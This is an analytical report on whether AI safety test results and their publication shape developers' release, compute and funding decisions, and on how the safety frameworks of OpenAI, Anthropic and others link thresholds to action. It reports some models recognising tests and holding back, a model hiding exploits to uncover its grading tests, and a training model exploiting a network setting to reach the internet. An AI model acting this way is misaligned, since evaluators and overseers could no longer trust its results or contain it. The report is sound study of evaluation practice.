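# Whether Published Safety Test Results Influence the Funding and Release of AI Systems

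## Safety test results, the decisions they might affect, and the kinds of link between them

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what harm an AI model could do or help someone do, or of how well its protections work. The companies that develop the most capable models run such tests, as do government institutes and independent groups, and many of the results are made public. People who press for publication usually hope that a bad result will delay a release, shift computing power towards protective work, or drive away a company's customers. Whether results have such effects is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because a result can appear alongside a decision without having influenced it.

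### What the tests measure and who runs them

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of large AI developers, describes three common ways of testing for dangerous abilities. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one it already considers safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), the developer infers that it poses no greater biological risk. A bottleneck assessment starts from experts' views about what stops people from causing severe harm. If novices fail because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can supply those skills. In a threat simulation, testers give novices a harmless task that stands in for a large part of a dangerous project, let some of them use the model, and measure how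 much more often that group succeeds.

Red-teaming tests a model's protections. Researchers try to get past them with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains. Developers also test how models behave, for instance whether a model working on its own reports the obstacles it met.

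Much of this testing happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard, but outsiders also take part. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviews the tests of two models that OpenAI released in November 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the security company Irregular tested the models' hacking ability, while SecureBio and Sequitur Research tested their knowledge of biology. OpenAI's own biological tests showed little progress over the previous Astra model, whereas Sequitur found large improvements. The blogger suspects that the model recognised some of the tests as tests and held back. This is a guess, though OpenAI does report more signs of such awareness than before. Anyone making a decision about GPT-6.2 Astra therefore had to weigh several results that did not all agree.

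Developers publish most of their findings in system cards, which accompany a model and describe its tests and the reasons for releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, internal use, threat modelling, safeguards, and biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. Some developers also issue risk reports, in which they argue how much danger their models pose as a whole. Government institutes write up their own tests, and independent groups rate or compare companies. One comparison site, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, presents the developers' disclosures as a set of trading cards.

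### The decisions at stake

Public release attracts the most attention of these decisions, and it is seldom a yes-or-no choice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. A test result might determine which customers get the full version without changing the launch date.

Internal deployment, when a developer's own staff and systems use the model, comes before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. The newest systems often go into internal use first, yet Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about public releases. Some of the researchers they cite suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules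 for these decisions.

A developer also has to decide which training runs to start, continue or stop, and how to divide computing power and staff between making models more capable and making them safer. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company could otherwise have sold that capacity or used it for research.

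People outside the company also make decisions that safety results could, in principle, affect. Hospitals and banks choose whether to buy a model. Insurers choose whether to cover the damage it might cause, and at what premium. Investors decide how much capital a developer gets, and governments award grants, contracts and access to public computers. Safety results could affect these decisions in very different ways, which can be sorted using an existing scheme.

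### Presentational, informed and formula links

Governments have long tried to make public spending respond to evidence of what it achieves. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, calls this performance budgeting and defines it as the systematic use of performance information to inform budget decisions (OECD, 2024). The OECD's classification of the practice applies fairly well to AI, and is worded most clearly in *Performance Budgeting* (Anderson, 2008), a guide for officials.

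In presentational budgeting, a ministry publishes its targets or results in official documents as background for legislators and citizens, but nobody intends the figures to affect how money is allocated. The equivalent in AI is a presentational link, in which a developer publishes test results alongside a decision but gives them no set role in it. The GPT-6.2 system card contains likely examples. For each area of risk that OpenAI tracks, the contents list separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess the danger level from "additional informational assessments". Judging by the headings, a surprising score on one of the additional assessments would not by itself have changed the level.

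When the link is informed, decision-makers consider the test results, but no rule fixes how much weight the results carry. Anderson describes performance-informed budgeting in these terms, with performance information considered alongside other information but not determining the sum. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, works in roughly this way. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, but what counts as sufficient is a matter of judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards.

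Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show how much a decision can depend on such judgement. Graders estimated that reproducing the work of expert teams in one biological exercise would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the source of this account, thezvi agrees with the conclusion but complains that nobody outside can tell which number would have reversed it. He describes the procedure this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He is only one reader, but he does identify the weak point of an informed link, which is that an observer can see the numbers and the decision and still not know what connects them.

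A formula link removes that uncertainty because a rule set in advance determines how the result affects the decision or the amount of money. The OECD calls this direct performance budgeting, and the IMF (2008), summarising the OECD's scheme, also uses the word "formula". Anderson gives the example of a university whose funding next year depends on how many students complete a Master's degree. Dubrow (2022) adds that a budget formula is based on results, whereas the looser forms may also use targets. Particular sectors use such formulas, but no OECD country reports using them for its whole budget.

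Purely mechanical links between test results and decisions are hard to find in AI. An example would be an agency that bought a model only if it refused at least 99% of a fixed list of harmful requests. The closest equivalent in developers' own policies is the tripwire. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers, citing Meta as an example, attach outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development" to a capability threshold, while Anthropic and OpenAI use thresholds to trigger successive levels of protection. Even when the outcome follows automatically once a model reaches the threshold, deciding whether it has done so can require judgement, for example if a committee has to interpret a dozen tests.

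The OECD also recognises a managerial use of results, in which an organisation uses them to run itself better and change how its people behave. For example, after tests showed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak (trick into answering forbidden requests), the company adjusted their threshold for refusing. Such a result can be useful without affecting a launch or budget. The OECD's 2024 paper treats managerial budgeting as a form of informed budgeting, whereas its paper on the 2018 survey ranked it as a stronger link than informed budgeting but a weaker one than direct budgeting. The earlier ranking seems less helpful for AI companies, since an engineering team may respond to a result at once while the executives who approve releases ignore it.

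### When a result has influence

A stronger link often means a greater effect, but the kind of link describes only the procedure. A committee may read an entire safety evaluation and then make the decision it would have made anyway. The IMF observes that in informed budgeting, other factors can override performance information and usually do. OECD's *Informed spending decisions* lists among the most persistent problems that ministries have the information but budgets still follow past spending.

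A test result influences a decision if a different result would have led to a different decision. This is a counterfactual claim, about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose, so nobody can observe it directly. A result can influence a decision even when plans don't change. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds nothing alarming and launches it on the planned day. If an alarming score would have stopped the launch, the reassuring score influenced the decision, although an outsider sees only a launch that went to schedule.

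It is easier to make the opposite mistake and credit a test result with a decision that followed it, when both may have had a common cause. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin's headline connects the rewrite with the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the summary connects it with Astra nearing a critical cyber threshold. The breach and the assessment of Astra both came before the rewrite, and growing hacking ability plausibly caused both. The assessment may have been decisive, or OpenAI might have rewritten the framework after the breach regardless of the test results.

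An incident can lead a company to act without a test result. On 20 September 2026 a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This was a large decision about computing power, but an event during training prompted it, so the pause should not count as evidence that evaluations work.

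The company may also have already decided to release the model. A launch takes months of preparation, and executives who receive late test results may have no real intention of changing course. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced the release, reported that the model had reached the company's Critical cyber threshold, and said it had strengthened the protections accordingly. There is a fairly good case that the result influenced the protections, because OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards at a Critical rating, and the company had said as much in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. This is still the company's own account of its motives. The document offers no evidence about whether any test result would have prevented the release.

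Several results can also support the same action, so that changing one of them would not change the decision. GPT-6.2 Astra was already at the Critical level for cyber when OpenAI assessed its biological capabilities. The blogger thezvi was unsure whether it deserved the Critical level in biology too, and wrote that he would worry more about the answer if the cyber rating were not already in place. To the extent that the same safeguards cover both dangers, the biological result could have less influence on the decision, even if it was sound.

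Comparing cases helps if they really are similar. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* points out that OpenAI first restricted its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams, then two weeks later put models with comparable capabilities on open sale. However, the public models had stricter safeguards, and OpenAI reserved the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals for a small, separately approved group. The open sale therefore does not rule out the capability result as the reason for the earlier restriction, although nobody could have predicted the terms of sale from a capability score alone.

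### A result and its publication

A company knows its own test results before anyone else does and can act on them without publishing them. OpenAI's correction of the refusal settings in GPT-6.2, for example, did not depend on anyone outside the company reading the results. The effect of publishing a result is the difference between what people do once it is public and what they would have done had it stayed private. Much praise for transparency confuses this with the effect of the result itself. If a developer delays a model because of a private test and later describes the delay in a system card, the delay may be due entirely to the test and not at all to the card.

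Publication can affect decisions before it happens. A developer who expects to publish a test result may fix the weakness first, word the finding more gently, or not run the test. Comparing behaviour before and after the publication date would miss these responses. A published result also cannot directly affect decisions made before it came out. OpenAI staff were already using the GPT-6.2 models internally before the system card came out, so its publication could have influenced the decision to allow that use only through the company's expectation of having to publish.

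A published result can influence a decision in several ways. It may trigger a legal duty, or give a court or legislator evidence that they would otherwise lack. Publication matters less to a regulator that can demand results in private. Customers are a more immediate audience, and they may respond in either direction. A bank that reads that a model is good at finding software flaws could refuse to connect it to its systems, or could buy it at once, following PYMNTS's argument to banks that attackers now have the same tools. For investors and insurers, too, a high cyber score is evidence of both a valuable product and a possible liability.

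Recruits and existing staff can use published results to decide where to work, which gives companies a reason to care about their safety records when researchers are scarce. The press and independent commentators can affect a company's reputation. In his review of Mythos 5.2, thezvi objected to Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomous research. He contrasted the finding with an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. Without published material, he would have had little to object to. His objection may or may not change Anthropic's next decision.

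Rival developers also read system cards and may adopt a safeguard described there, or learn from a high score that a capability is within reach and try to develop it sooner. A developer may also justify a release by arguing that its model adds little risk because a comparable one is already on the market.

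## How far a test result can settle a decision

Some release decisions would be the same no matter what a test found or how carefully the testers worked. A short calculation shows when this happens and why the weaknesses of real tests matter.

### When a result can change the decision

Suppose a developer has to release a model or hold it back. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and c the loss from holding a model back, whether or not it is dangerous. The expected loss is pL if the developer releases the model and c if it doesn't. The developer should therefore hold the model back when pL is greater than c, which means when p is greater than c/L.

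Suppose the developer puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 10% before testing. The test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 harmless models. So 80 of the 260 flagged models are dangerous, and a flag raises the probability from 10% to about 31%. Of the 740 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the probability from 10% to about 2.7%.

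The result can change the decision only if c/L lies between those two figures. At 5%, where the loss from releasing a dangerous model is 20 times the loss from holding one back, the developer should hold a flagged model and release one that passes. At 1%, even a model that passes is too risky to release, while at 50% the developer should release even a flagged model. In either of these last two cases, a developer could run the test properly and publish every detail, and still have no reason to act on the result.

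Testing helps most when the decision was close before the test. If c/L is 10%, the developer is indifferent beforehand, and using the test cuts the expected loss by 0.054L, from 0.10L to 0.046L. If c/L is 5%, the reduction is only 0.017L.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that c/L is 5% for society as a whole, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage and all of the cost of holding back. The developer's own ratio is then 50%. A test result that ought to settle the question for the public may not change the developer's choice, unless the developer is made to bear more of the loss.

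The same rule applies to measures milder than holding a model back. If c is the cost of extra safeguards and L is the loss they would prevent, c/L may be much lower than it is for holding the model back, so a test result may justify stronger protections even when it falls far short of justifying a halt to the launch. OpenAI's release of Astra with strengthened protections fits this pattern.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend that before building a test, testers identify the decision it will inform, then the threats relevant to that decision, the abilities those threats require, and the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. Experts should agree on those levels at the design stage, because a dispute does more damage once the score is known.

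This is good advice, but it doesn't provide the missing numbers. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models a real test would flag, because measuring that would require a set of models already known to be dangerous. The calculation also assumes that nobody has influenced the scores to get the decision they want.

### Small samples and disputed scoring

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 out of 10 attempts at a dangerous task. The observed rate is 30%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the developer had set its threshold at 50%, the true rate could be on either side. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%. Even ten failures in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 30%.

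Repeating one task also reveals little about other tasks, so testers need many different ones, including some that are too hard for the model. METR had too few hard tasks when it measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show its upper limit.

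The problem was worse with the next model METR tested, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR could therefore say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours.

More tasks would not have resolved the trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because there the estimate depended on what counted as success. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to mark it. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

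| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

None of the three ways of handling cheating is obviously right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the exploit may be a worrying skill in itself. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If a safety framework had required action at 50 hours, the best estimate would have been below that threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two.

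METR did not consider any of the time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

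### Elicitation and testing time

An AI system may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers didn't bring the ability out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and testers do it with better prompts, suitable tools, more computing power or further training. However much effort they put in, someone else may later elicit more. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 paper that presents a formal model of such testing, therefore treats test results as an estimate of the lower bound of what AI systems can do.

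In the earlier example, poor elicitation would make a pass much less informative without changing how informative a flag is. Suppose it halves every model's chance of being flagged, so that the test flags 40% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A flag still raises p to 31%, because the ratio between the two rates hasn't changed. But a pass now lowers p only to 6.9%, instead of 2.7%. A developer whose c/L is 5% should then hold the model whatever the result, whereas before, a pass would have justified releasing it.

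A model might also deliberately underperform, or behave well because it recognises a test. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's behavioural tests, and pointed to some mild misconduct that the tests had missed.

Developers can allow for hidden ability by leaving a safety margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that a developer who claims a model is incapable of serious harm must show a large margin, because better tools may make the model more capable after release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a related practice. Because developers cannot test constantly, they set the pass mark so that a model fails while it is still some months, or some amount of training, short of the dangerous level. A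 wide margin makes a pass more reassuring, but it also means flagging more harmless models.

Good elicitation takes time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation. It also calls for testers to match the skill and resources of the people who might misuse the model.

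As far as is known, outside testers have mostly had little time with models before release. miclchen used an AI model to gather the published figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and spot-checked the results. According to the system cards it quotes, METR had 7 days with an early version of GPT-4.5, SecureBio had 8 days with GPT-5.5, and the UK AI Security Institute had 3 working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. GPT-5 had the longest documented window among recent models. METR received a first version four weeks before release and spent three weeks evaluating it.

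These figures don't show that anyone broke the code. GPT-4.5 came out before the code was published, the 20 days are an example of an appropriate testing time, and many developers don't disclose testing times at all. The companies' own teams may also have had longer. But a test designed, run and analysed in three working days can hardly have explored much of what a model can do, so passing it should change p very little.

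### Results before and after safeguards

Testers can examine a model with its safeguards removed, to learn what it can do, or with them in place, to learn what an ordinary user could get it to do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either result alone can mislead.

If a model lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests, it is probably safe to release in any form. If it lacks the abilities but complies with the requests, release may still be safe, but the developer has learned that its safeguards would not contain a more capable successor. A model that has the abilities but reliably refuses may be suitable for a hosted service, where the company keeps control, but not for release as a downloadable file, since users could train the refusals away. A model that has the abilities and complies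 needs better safeguards before any release.

When a model refuses, testers can't tell whether it has a dangerous ability unless they also test it without safeguards, and those tests don't show whether the safeguards would hold. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company disclosures in early 2025, they found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards on. Anthropic had tested for weapons-related abilities with a version that seldom refused, but had not reported results for the protected model. OpenAI's report on o1 covered both kinds of test.

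Outsiders' access has since improved, at least in some cases. The European Commission's code calls for giving evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, and OpenAI gave METR what it called a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the finished one.

Even a complete pair of results applies only where the safeguards are running. Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to block help with biological weapons, did not run on the platforms the company used to collect human feedback between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A test of the fully protected model would have overstated the protection in place during those exchanges.

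### What outside reviewers concluded

Some developers combine their results in a risk report to argue for a conclusion about the overall danger. An outside reviewer can then check whether the evidence supports that conclusion. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic reported that METR and an internal review team both agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence.

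The gap between conclusion and evidence was wider in Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, which METR reviewed in May 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the model had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

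The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Such an answer is almost useless for a decision that depends on whether a probability is above or below 5%.

Five of the 16 participants had first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it objected that Anthropic had followed up only with the participants whose answers implied more risk.

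METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's original evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 was automating any key field of research. METR similarly relied on public use in its March review of the sabotage report, where it agreed that the risk was very low but said it would have been less confident without weeks of use free of major incidents.

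This is sensible reasoning about the risk in May, but it does little to justify the decision in February, because Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when the evidence that persuaded METR came in. Waiting to see what happens is also a poor way to test for catastrophe, since it would reveal the danger only once a catastrophe had happened. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey in response to the review, but that would only change the report, months after the launch.

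Later experience can also increase the estimated risk. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. It said it was more uncertain after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents, rather than the scores, prompted the change.

Reviewers depend on developers for access, and the terms of that access affect how much weight the reviewers' agreement deserves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, and OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that rested on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight. If developers used such powers, the public would see only the favourable reviews. Anthropic provided some protection against this by letting METR disclose throughout that a review was under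 way, so its absence would have been noticeable. METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review.

Redaction was a larger problem in November, when METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions. He accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help others speed up too.

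According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had apparently already been crossed. Outsiders have Cotra's opinion, but not all of the findings behind it.

### When a test can no longer rule out danger

A test is saturated when models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. In the earlier example, a saturated test would flag every model, dangerous or not. The developer could never get a reassuring result, and a flag would leave p at its starting value of 10%.

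Biology tests had largely reached this point by May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. Anthropic's policy reserved these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons such as pandemic pathogens. Anthropic described the protections as precautionary and wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible." It didn't claim to have measured such an ability in the model.

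Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight companies' tests and largely agreed with the decision. A low score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous. Answering questions about laboratory work differs from doing it, and the tests barely cover manual skill or access to equipment.

People who read the same high score can therefore disagree about p, depending on how hard they think the practical work is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give too much weight to unwritten, hands-on knowledge and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case is evidence against treating practical skill as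 a dependable barrier, though one case involving chemicals doesn't show that novices could do the same with viruses. Another multiple-choice test would not resolve this disagreement. Epoch AI thinks trials in real laboratories are probably necessary, but doubts that even these would settle it completely.

Under a measured threshold, a developer must apply protections once there is evidence of danger, whereas the newer "cannot rule out" wording requires them unless there is good evidence of safety. The newer rule is more cautious, and it is reasonable if the protections are a small burden compared with the harm. It also leaves a great deal to judgement, because every developer has some doubt about every capable model and nobody has said how much doubt is enough to require protections.

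Anthropic's next biological threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic had applied protections to Opus 4 because of doubt about that model, but it did not treat its doubt about Mythos 5 as a crossing. For Opus 5, it concluded by comparison that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5, and it applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Opus 4.8. Such comparisons save effort, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one.

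There may be a good reason to treat the two thresholds differently. If the response to CB-2 would cost more relative to the harm it prevents, c/L is higher and the developer should require a higher p before acting. But a company that just didn't want to bear the cost could give the same explanation, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies without knowing what probability would have changed the decision.

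Whether a model's protections are adequate is also a matter of judgement. In its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that there might be several reasonable ways to interpret its requirement that the safeguards be robust against persistent misuse. A developer in this position decides both whether its doubts about a model are serious enough to require protection and whether the protection is good enough to permit release.

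## The rules developers have written for acting on test results

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results call for which protections or restrictions. Most large developers now have one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey of twelve such policies. Nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. How tightly such a condition binds the company depends on how the policy words each step between the test and the decision.

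### From threshold to decision at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, covers biological and chemical abilities, cyber abilities, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold, and the cyber thresholds are defined without scores. A model reaches High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

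OpenAI next runs automated tests on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group then makes its finding by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which can include doubts about the tests themselves. The group may find that the model has reached High or Critical, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study such as a laboratory trial. A score above the indicative threshold doesn't commit the group to any of these.

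If the group decides on High, it uses a second report to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient for release. OpenAI lists possible safeguards but calls the list illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post criticising the 2025 text, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI also wants the group to try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours adding protections over delaying release.

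OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice of the company's advisory group, and a committee of the board oversees the leadership. In November 2026 OpenAI added that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. But it said only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

The last step is publication, and for major deployments OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the results in each category, its reasons for deploying, and anything else that was "decisive", though it may redact or summarise.

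Under OpenAI's rules, test results inform decisions at almost every step but don't determine them. The rule for Critical models comes closest to a formula. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the rule, so it can end the halt by writing one.

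OpenAI applied the rule to Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, which concluded that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability. Because of this doubt, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra worked with tools. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it would "evolve" the framework. It also delayed parts of Astra's development, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. By the time OpenAI formally declared on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, it had also decided that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release, and it announced both in the same post.

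Loose drafting also makes a breach hard to prove. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to keep its own commitments with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber. The dispute was about protections against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI lists these protections among its requirements for a High cyber model in large-scale internal use, but the risk description beside that list refers to danger "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods. If that phrase limits the requirement, a model without the ability doesn't need the protections. Both readings are defensible, and OpenAI decides which one to apply.

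### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by a model's consequences. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift here means help beyond what attackers would have without generative AI. To apply this definition, the company has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. A test score is only one input to this estimate. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore count as High at OpenAI and fall short of the threshold at Google DeepMind. Someone also has to decide what counts as "sufficient" and "severe", so this is an informed link, and probably a looser one than OpenAI's.

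Meta and xAI have tried firmer wording. Meta uses tripwires such as "do not release", but the company still makes the judgement about the threshold. xAI went further by setting numerical limits in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

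These rules come close to formula links, and an outsider with the same test questions could check them. But their strictness depends on the threshold chosen, and a model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would pass.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to protections that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, and to pausing if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

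Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) lists Anthropic's own plans for each capability threshold alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standards are mostly in the industry list. For example, if AI can automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold consists of security research projects, fuller records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, stronger red-teaming and published risk reports. Anthropic writes of the industry standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

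Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

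Some commitments remain firm, such as Anthropic's statement that it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Version 3.1 of the policy also made explicit that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but it always had that freedom, and outsiders can't use it to make the company pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* similarly notes that Anthropic says the public goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments, although missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

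According to the version history kept by Anthropic (2026), the company said on 10 February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic would have had to produce an affirmative case about the risks of misalignment if a model crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The timing raises the suspicion that the company wanted to escape an obligation that was about to apply, but it is also consistent with the company having found that its old thresholds didn't work. In any case, Anthropic had already begun writing sabotage reports without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

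Anthropic's revision of its biological threshold raises the same difficulty. Until May, the upper threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic admitted "many models already" gave such help if the wording was read literally. It argued that this reading didn't match the danger it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording.

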